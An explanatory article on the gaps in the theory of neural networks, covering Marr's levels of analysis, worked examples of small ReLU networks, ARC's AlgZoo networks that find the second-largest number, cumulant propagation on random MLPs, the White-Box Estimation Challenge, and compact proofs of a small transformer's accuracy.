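# Gaps in the theory of neural networks: why no one can yet give a precise account of what a trained network computes

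## What can be seen in a trained network and what remains unexplained

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small calculating units, with adjustable numbers that a computer sets by working through examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, predict the structure of proteins and produce the text of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but no general method yet turns those numbers into an exact statement of what the network computes and why it works.

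### Units, layers and training

The calculating units go by the name of neurons. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, trace the name to a simplified model of the nerve cell from 1943, and add that language processing no longer draws on the biology. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f. With two inputs:

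activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input. Weights and biases make up the network's parameters, and researchers often call both "weights". A common choice for the nonlinear function f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Without the nonlinear function, the extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The number of neurons, their arrangement and the choice of f make up the architecture. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines an architecture as a family of networks, from which a particular setting of the parameters picks out one member.

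A network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output is small enough to work by hand. Let its task be "exclusive or": for inputs of 0 or 1, the output should be 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. These parameters will do it:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
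| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single neuron cannot do this, because no straight line separates the two inputs whose answer is 1 from the two whose answer is 0. The middle layer solves the problem by moving the inputs to new positions. The course notes *Breaking Through* treat moving inputs in this way as the principle behind all of deep learning. In this network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of activations, and a straight line separates that pair from the activations for the other two inputs. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes it.

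A person can choose these nine parameters (six weights and three biases, two of them zero) by hand, but nobody can do this for a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, so its parameters have to be set by training. Training uses examples with known answers. It also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The usual procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it.

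Suppose the last weight in the network above starts at −1 instead of −2, and the rest stay fixed. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0, so the squared error is 1. The slope of that loss with respect to the weight is twice the error times h₂, which is 2. With a step size of 0.25, the weight moves to −1.5, the output drops to 0.5 and the loss drops to 0.25. Each further step halves the remaining error, and the weight approaches −2. A real training run adjusts all the parameters together, using many examples. The aim is generalisation, which means good performance on inputs that were not in the training data.

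Large language models use the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe as the standard architecture for such models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and holds a list of numbers for each. Training adjusts its parameters to predict the next token from those before it. The transformer adds attention to the layers described so far. For each token, an attention layer computes a score for every token it may draw on, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and takes an average weighted by those shares. Some university lecture notes, also titled *Transformers*, call this a "learned, content-dependent weighted average". Attention can thus carry information from one token to another, whereas the ordinary layers in between process each token separately, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) explain. Both kinds of layer add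 their results to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The arithmetic is elementary throughout, but there can be a vast amount of it because the design scales to networks with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### A complete description that explains little

The nine parameters of the small network determine its output on every possible input, and in that sense they describe it completely. The same is true of a language model's parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and loss value during training. Outsiders have less access, because companies keep the weights and training data of many leading systems private, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*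 (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) notes. But even the developers, who have the weights and design the training process, almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a theory of how networks learn is complexity, not opacity. Architecture, data and learning rule interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions. Complexity is also the main obstacle to understanding a trained network. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box": "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

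We lack a shorter description that would let a person predict the network's behaviour on new inputs and see why it behaves that way. The small network does have such a description. When no input is negative, the output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then falls at the same rate. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard for larger networks. They consider a network's decision-making understood when knowing its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

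Reading the weights directly does not yet meet that standard, even when a language model reads them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model called Astra received only the raw parameters of small networks that encode simple games, about seventeen thousand numbers. It had no tools and could not run the networks. Astra reliably worked out the layout of the games but missed mechanics such as which action whacks a mole.

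There may also be no short description of what a trained network computes. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They think anything people would call understanding must be compact, and they doubt that every skill can be described compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No such set of rules is known for Go, and however many rules a player writes down, the ones left out still matter. Much of what a capable system must store consists of facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them, and these facts do not follow from a few principles.

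The standard reply is that temperature and pressure predict a great deal about a gas even though nobody tracks its particles one by one. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique, and they expect trained networks to be hard to summarize for much the same reason. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, but they seek only laws for coarse statistics of training and performance. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map as large as the world. Both sides could be right, since a law for a network's average error might exist even if no readable account of its individual decisions does.

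### Three things an account could mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "account". It can mean the input-output function, that is, which output goes with which input. It can mean the algorithm, the steps by which the network gets from one to the other. Or it can mean the reason training produced this network and no other. A second network for exclusive or shows how far apart these are:

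h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The second network gives the same four answers as the first but computes them differently. The first adds the inputs and, if the total exceeds 1, subtracts it from 2, while the second takes the size of the difference between the inputs. The table of four answers is therefore not enough to distinguish the networks. On the input (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the table, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

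If those four cases were the training data, both networks would have a loss of zero, so the data could not explain why training produced one rather than the other. The explanation would have to come from the starting values, the learning rule and the architecture. These make training favor some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias, and the final weights do not record it.

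### Marr's levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed the best-known scheme for separating such questions. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argued that one must understand any information-processing device at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device encodes its inputs and outputs and the steps it uses to turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical machinery.

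Marr's own example is a cash register. It adds because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions define addition, but they don't determine whether the machine works in decimal or binary. A child with a pencil may carry digits by the same algorithm as the machine.

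The same exercise works for exclusive or, using two switches that control one lamp on a staircase. The lamp should be off when both switches are down, and flipping either switch should always change it. These two conditions determine the answer for all four switch positions, which settles the computational level. They don't determine whether the controller adds the inputs and folds the sum back or takes their difference, and either method could be carried out on a chip or on paper. Conversely, someone who knew every weight of the controller but had never heard of the staircase could calculate each output and still not know why that function was wanted.

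Ku and colleagues apply the levels to language models. They put the training objective, predicting the next token, at the top level. People wrote this objective, so they know exactly what it is. From the objective alone, one can predict that a model will do better when the correct answer is probable text than when it is improbable text, but this does not show what steps the model takes to reach any answer.

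Marr's scheme has no obvious place for training. His "why" concerns whether a computation suits its task, not how the device came about. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) proposed adding learning as a further level above the computational one. He also printed his colleagues' objections. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own, and Joel Leibo did not see how anyone could describe a system completely at a level called "learning". People often confuse the learning procedure with the computation it produces, and Nishihara's point helps to avoid this. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), some earlier work applied Marr's levels to the learning process, so "the algorithm" meant the procedure that sets the weights. Knowing that procedure is not enough to work out which calculation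 the finished weights carry out.

Other critics, such as Pillow (2024) in *Marr’s three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, reject the scheme altogether. Pillow argues that the levels separate cleanly in digital computers but poorly in brains, and that in deep learning the architecture and the learning rule are often fundamental to what a network can compute. The small network partly supports his view, because its weights are both its wiring and its program, and changing a weight from −2 to −1 alters both. It is therefore safer to use Marr's levels as a list of questions than as a set of parts to look for inside a network.

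### Four questions about a trained network

Researchers have asked four questions about specific networks, ranging from one with 10 parameters to large language models. The most direct question is what a network computes, and an answer must give both the function and the algorithm. This is the main question in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithm a trained network carries out. The field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as Simon and colleagues observe, so it matters how each study measures success. Researchers also can't assume that each neuron represents one property of the input, because a network may encode more properties than it has neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition.

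Another question is how well a network performs its task. A network that computes exclusive or can be tested on all four possible inputs, but nobody can test a network on every possible photograph. In practice, people run the network on a sample of inputs and average the loss. This average doesn't explain why the network performs as it does, and a sample can easily miss a rare failure. A theory would derive the average loss from either the weights or the conditions of training. The programme that Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics takes the second approach.

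Another question is whether a network has learned a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that underlie its data. Good answers are weak evidence that it has, because networks can agree on every training example and still differ on other inputs, as the two small networks do. It is hard to find a test that a collection of shortcuts could not pass.

The last question is how a network's representations differ from human ones. People and networks may do equally well on a task while relying on different features. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to encode, though this term has no agreed definition either. Accuracy alone does not reveal the difference, so researchers borrow methods from psychology, such as asking which objects seem alike. Sharkey and colleagues remark that no one has a mechanistic understanding of how people write text, so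 the comparison has a gap on the human side as well.

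## Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters that find the second-largest number

Very small networks are a natural place to look for a complete account. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC's researchers also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

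Earlier researchers also sought full accounts of small networks, such as ones that balance parentheses or do modular addition. But ARC thinks the field has put too little work into slightly complex networks and too much into partial accounts of enormous ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the small networks trained on them.

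### The network and its equations

The best-studied networks in the collection receive a sequence of numbers and have to output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time. A recurrent network keeps a list of activations, the hidden state, and updates it with the same weights after each number. With d hidden neurons and a sequence of n numbers, the equations are:

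h₀ = 0
hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + B xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1
logits = C hₙ

The logits are scores, one for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. Positions are numbered from 0. For a network with d neurons that reads n numbers, B has d weights, A has d² and C has nd, and there are no biases. The network therefore has 10 parameters with two neurons and two numbers, 32 with four neurons and three numbers, and 432 with sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

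When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC gives a handcrafted set of 10 weights, all of them 1 or −1, that always finds it. If p and q are the two hidden neurons, each new number x changes them as follows:

new p = ReLU(−p + q + x)
new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

At the end, the score for position 0 is p − q and the score for position 1 is q − p.

On the input (3, 1), both neurons start at zero. Reading the 3 gives p = ReLU(3) = 3 and q = ReLU(−3) = 0. Reading the 1 gives p = ReLU(−3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and q = ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The table shows these values beside those for the input (1, 3).

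| Input | (p, q) after the first number | (p, q) after the second number | Scores for positions 0 and 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | −2 and 2 | position 1 |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 and −2 | position 0 |

Both answers point to the 1. The method works for any two different numbers, because the final values are always p = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and q = ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The exclusive-or network that computes the size of a difference uses the same two neurons. Here the scores also keep the sign of the difference, and the sign shows which number is smaller.

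### Why the trained version errs once in 13,000 inputs

The trained parameters are not such round numbers. ARC tests the networks on inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the trained 10-parameter network gets about one in 13,000 wrong.

To find out why, ARC first rescaled the neurons. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output if the weights applied to that activation are divided by the same constant, so ARC could set the two input weights to exactly 1 and −1. The other eight weights have the same signs as in the handcrafted network, but in A the two negative weights lie between −1 and 0, and the two positive weights are 1 or more.

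If x₀ is positive, the two neurons' final values are p = ReLU(x₁ − ax₀) and q = ReLU(cx₀ − x₁), where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. Suppose for simplicity that the output weights count both neurons equally. When x₁ is well above x₀, only p is active, and when it is well below, only q is, and the answer is right in both cases. When x₁ is close to x₀, both neurons are active and the answer depends on the sign of (a + c)x₀ − 2x₁. The network gets all of these close cases right only if a + c = 2, so a can be below 1 if c is above 1 by the same amount.

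With the invented values a = 0.9 and c = 1.102, the sum is 2.002, and the network switches its answer at x₁ = 1.001x₀ instead of at the correct point, x₁ = x₀. So on the input (1, 1.0005), it picks 1.0005 as the smaller number.

In the real network, the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048. The network gives wrong answers for inputs in two thin wedges between the line x₁ = x₀ and the line where it switches its answer, one wedge for positive inputs and one for negative. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is 1/2,048 divided by the 2π radians of a full circle. That is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

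### Two measures of an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's weights and structure rather than from sampled runs. Such an estimate can still be poor. For a network that chooses among ten positions, someone could estimate 10% accuracy without looking at the weights. ARC therefore uses two measures of an estimate's quality.

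One test compares the squared error of the estimated accuracy with the squared error from sampling on the same compute budget. The 10-parameter network passes easily. A handful of operations gives its accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

The other measure, surprise accounting, counts coincidences in bits. A yes-or-no check that could equally have gone either way costs one bit, and a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ costs 11. The total includes the checks made while building the estimate, plus any surprise that remains in the network's actual accuracy once the estimate is known. For the two-number network, a guess of 50% requires no checks, but it would make the near-perfect accuracy extremely surprising. ARC's analysis costs about 40 bits:

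| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons, which leaves an exactly equivalent network | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights in A is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce that the difference between the scores consists of six linear pieces | 0 |
| Check which input has the larger coefficient in four of the pieces | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the two pieces where close calls fall | 22 |
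| Surprise left in the actual accuracy | about 0 |

The standard for full understanding is that the total surprise should be no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training searches for weights that work, so it produces some coincidences. An explanation that relies on many more coincidences than training could have produced probably leaves out whatever connects them.

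ARC finds it plausible that 40 bits meets this standard, since training probably had to bring the coefficients in the close-call pieces together. This is a judgement, because nobody measured how many bits of optimisation the training supplied. The storage size of the weights gives only a loose upper limit of 320 bits, assuming ten weights at 32 bits each.

### Symmetries in the 32-parameter network

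The analysis of the 10-parameter network checks every linear piece. This method doesn't scale, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, and each number a recurrent network reads acts like another layer. In a much deeper network, the checks would take far more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling.

The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and correctly identifies the second-largest 98.5% of the time. ARC considers it already too deep for piece-by-piece checking to count as an adequate explanation. ARC's researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

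A symmetry in the handcrafted 10-parameter network halves the number of cases to check. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of p and q, which reverses the scores. The results for inputs with a positive first number therefore also give the results for inputs with a negative one. A trained network obeys such a symmetry only roughly, so each shortcut based on one saves calculation and bits but adds some error.

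ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which rely on different approximate symmetries and need different amounts of computation. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so the researchers also added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many noisy versions. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. Their analysis also let them construct a better network by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

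So the large advantage over sampling at 10 parameters had already shrunk to rough parity at 32.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

With sixteen hidden neurons and ten numbers to read, the 432-parameter network reaches an accuracy of 95.3%. Checking all its linear pieces is out of the question, so ARC looked for features in the hidden state. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated circuit. After rescaling, and leaving out small weights, they follow these rules:

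new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)
new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Their sum is a running maximum, the largest number so far (or zero, if every number so far is negative). Neuron 2 holds the maximum as it stood before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. The proof uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)
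new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)
new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

These rules produce the following activations when the first three numbers are 1, 3 and 2:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, n₇ is 1 because the latest number, 2, is 1 less than the maximum, 3. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the latest one. Without that 3, the maximum is 2, so n₆ is 0. Neuron 1 instead leaves out the number two places before the latest one, which is 1. The maximum is still 3, so n₁ is 1.

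ARC calls these features leave-one-out maxima. They suit the task because leaving out the largest number turns the maximum into the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change the maximum. The researchers built by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time.

ARC still considers this account incomplete. The analysis relies on five neurons having few strong connections, but most of the other eleven are more densely connected. The handcrafted network has more neurons than the trained one, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The rules above also leave out small weights. The resulting errors matter more as the neurons become more complex, and nobody has worked out how large they are. As a result, the features don't give an adequate estimate of the 95.3%.

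One reader of the post fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a linear formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but conceded that this was far from complete by ARC's standards. Another found that accuracy rises to 100% when every input except the two largest is set to zero, and falls sharply when almost any neuron is switched off. This reader proposed that the hidden state moves along a spiral after each large input, and that the output weights turn its position on the spiral into a position in the sequence. This explains much more than a list of weights does, but neither reader had used their account to estimate the accuracy from the weights.

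ARC has posed that step as an open challenge, which is to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy mechanistically and matches sampling's squared error with the same amount of computation. ARC would regard success as a major research breakthrough. Full understanding, as measured by surprise accounting, would be even harder to achieve.

### The matching sampling principle

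ARC has a general reason to think such methods exist, and it wants them because sampling works badly for rare events. ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and finding that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

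The general claim is the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture, θ its parameters and x a random input. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so with ε = 0.01 it takes 10,000 runs to reduce the squared error to a ten-thousandth of the variance. ARC's first version of the principle proposes that every architecture has an estimator G that can do as well. For any parameters θ there should be an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that:

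(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)]

G may take no longer than sampling would, up to a constant factor, and it must be mechanistic.

This version has a flaw, which ARC points out. The explanation π could simply state the answer, and G could copy it. The repair gives the network a second input, c, called the context. G now has to estimate the average output for a context picked at random, and the error is averaged over contexts:

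E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

When there are many contexts, a short explanation has to contain information about the network that is useful across them, because listing a separate answer for each one would make it too long.

The principle is useful only if someone can also find π. ARC therefore proposes another version, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, tracks the weights as they change, and builds the explanation in about the same time as training takes.

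The principle's weak point is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Sampling already meets the limits on time and average error, so without that word the principle would be trivial. ARC illustrates the intended meaning with an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network's structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. An estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because the runs show the output for only those 100 inputs and there is no structural reason to expect the others to be similar. By ARC's rough test, which it admits is not entirely correct, a method is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. ARC's researchers think they agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their own work, but outsiders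 cannot prove or refute the principle as it stands.

### Wide networks with random weights

The strongest evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied plain layered networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer has n neurons, and the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. The task is to use the weights of one such network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs.

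For example, one can calculate the average output of a single ReLU neuron without running any inputs. If its two inputs are independent standard Gaussians and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8, their weighted sum is also a standard Gaussian, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average of ReLU over a standard Gaussian is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. After the first layer, the activations are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the method, cumulant propagation, tracks statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

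Wu and colleagues prove two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. For any ε that does not shrink faster than some power of 1/n, the basic method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n²/ε²), where O(·) ignores constant factors. Sampling takes the same time, since it makes 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. If ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², a more compact way of storing the cumulants cuts the time to O(n/ε²), which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

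The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with about 2 × 10¹⁰ samples per network as the reference. At that width, the faster versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues expect them to outperform sampling again in still wider networks.

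Cumulant propagation did particularly well on rare events. With N samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once an event's probability falls below 1/N. Using as much compute as about 5,700 samples require, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% even for events 100 times rarer than this threshold.

This result has several limits that keep it from applying to the networks people use. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows, or in a narrow network when the required error becomes very small. The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in their current implementation minor operations take up most of the running time. Most importantly, the guarantees depend on random weights, and training makes weights depend on one another in ways that serve the task. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting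 trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but they leave this to future work. The theorems do not apply to the 432-parameter network because it is trained and recurrent.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC runs a public contest on the problem of depth with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, with a fixed limit on the number of arithmetic operations. Any method is allowed, but ARC wrote at the launch that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

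In the contest's warm-up round, the networks had 8 hidden layers, and variants of cumulant propagation combined with learned networks appeared to do best. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers at a width of 256, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For Phase 2 the organisers widened the networks to 1,024 neurons and halved the depth to 16 layers, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. AIcrowd is accepting entries until 17 October 2026, and it was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when it announced Phase 2.

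Phase 1 shows that ARC's existing tools work poorly on deep networks, even when the weights are random. It does not refute ARC's expectation, because that expectation concerns the best possible algorithm and contestants had only about six weeks.

One entry also shows why the missing definition of "mechanistic" matters. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of points and reported a score 4.2 times better than a sampling reference on the 50 public test networks. The method would pass ARC's rough test because the points are not random, but choosing them requires no knowledge of the network's structure. The contest has a separate prize for the best algorithmic contribution, which ARC awards at its discretion, with a preference for new mechanistic ideas (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026).

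### Explanations that no person can read

An explanation in ARC's sense may be as long as the network and just as hard to read. Many people would not call that understanding; Lillicrap and Kording, for example, hold that understanding has to be compact. If an algorithm read a huge file about the 432-parameter network and returned an accuracy of 95.3%, its user would have a figure that sampling already provides, but would still not know how the network finds the second-largest number.

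ARC accepts that no person may ever follow these explanations. It expects the mathematical structures in neural networks to be, in general, far too complex for people to understand fully, so it wants an algorithm to read the explanations instead. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". The explanations are meant to answer questions that people cannot settle by running the network, such as how often an AI system would do something catastrophic.

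This is a good answer for rare failures. A reliable estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure would be valuable even if nobody could follow the reasoning, and it would meet the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, which allows for practical goals as well as prediction. The answer is weaker for someone who wants to know what algorithm a network uses. The cases in this section show that either aim can be achieved without the other. The leave-one-out maxima in the 432-parameter network are easy to understand, but they can't be used to work out its accuracy. Cumulant propagation gives precise averages for random networks, which haven't been trained to carry out any algorithm.

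It is also unclear whether to trust an explanation that no one can read. ARC does not require the estimator to verify that the explanation it receives is true. In the version of the principle where the explanation develops alongside training, the assurance is a bound on the estimator's average error over the randomness of training. This bound can hold even if the estimate for one particular network is badly wrong. A proof about that network's accuracy would rule this out, if someone could find one short enough to check.

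## A transformer that finds the largest number, explained by proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer finds the largest of four numbers, then used that explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. ARC funded the work. The transformer has 8,320 parameters, about 19 times as many as the 432-parameter network, but its task is easier. Its inputs are also whole numbers from a fixed list, so a computer can check every possible input.

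### How the network finds the largest number

The network takes four numbers from 0 to 63, each a token, and gives a score to each of the 64 possible answers. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points (seeds), each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all inputs right.

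The transformer has one attention layer and no ordinary layers of neurons, and it gives its answer at the last position. Its weights affect the scores along three paths. The first, the QK circuit, determines how much the last position attends to each of the four numbers. The second, the OV circuit, determines what a number adds to the scores when it receives attention. The third, the direct path, lets the last number affect the scores without attention, but its effect is small.

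Multiplying out the weight matrices gives one 64-by-64 table for attention and another for the scores. A miniature version with only the numbers 0 to 3 shows how they work together. Suppose that attention triples with each step up in size, whatever the last number is:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative attention | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Suppose also that each number adds only to its own score:

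| Number attended to | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The network attends mostly to the largest number and copies what it attends to. On the input (1, 3, 0, 2), the numbers get relative attention of 3, 27, 1 and 9, for a total of 40. The number 3 therefore gets 27/40 of the attention and a score of 13.5. The scores for 2, 1 and 0 are 4.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the network answers 3.

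The trained networks behave much like the miniature. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, and it hardly depends on the last number or on the order of the sequence. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences. Numbers close to the largest cause more trouble. In the miniature, the input (2, 2, 2, 3) produces a tie because the three 2s together get as much attention as the 3. With a factor of 3.4, the 3 would get slightly more.

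### Turning the explanation into a guarantee

Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. It consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation guides the design of the program, but the argument doesn't assume that the explanation is true. If a network worked in some other way, the program would return a low b, but b would still be a valid lower bound. The argument treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to close this gap but leave that to future work.

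A proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations its program performs. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. An average can't be worse than the worst value in it, so a sequence that mixes several wrong numbers should mislead the network no more than one that repeats the worst of them. The program therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (10, 20, 50, 30), it checks simpler sequences such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). If the network gets all of the simpler ones right, it must get the original right too. The full argument is harder, because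 replacing one number also changes the attention that the others receive. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

Shorter proofs have to use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest receive little attention, so it hardly matters which ones they are. The program can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for what they add to the scores. It leaves sequences unproven if another number is within a few units of the largest, and counts them as wrong. For the network that the researchers examined most closely, these are about 6.9% of sequences.

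A proof's guarantee also weakens when it combines worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose a score is the sum of y and 10 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 10, but a program that takes the minimum of each term separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, as if y were 0 and 10 at once. Moving the part that depends on y into a single term before taking the minimum avoids this error. This change alone raised the average guarantee of one proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

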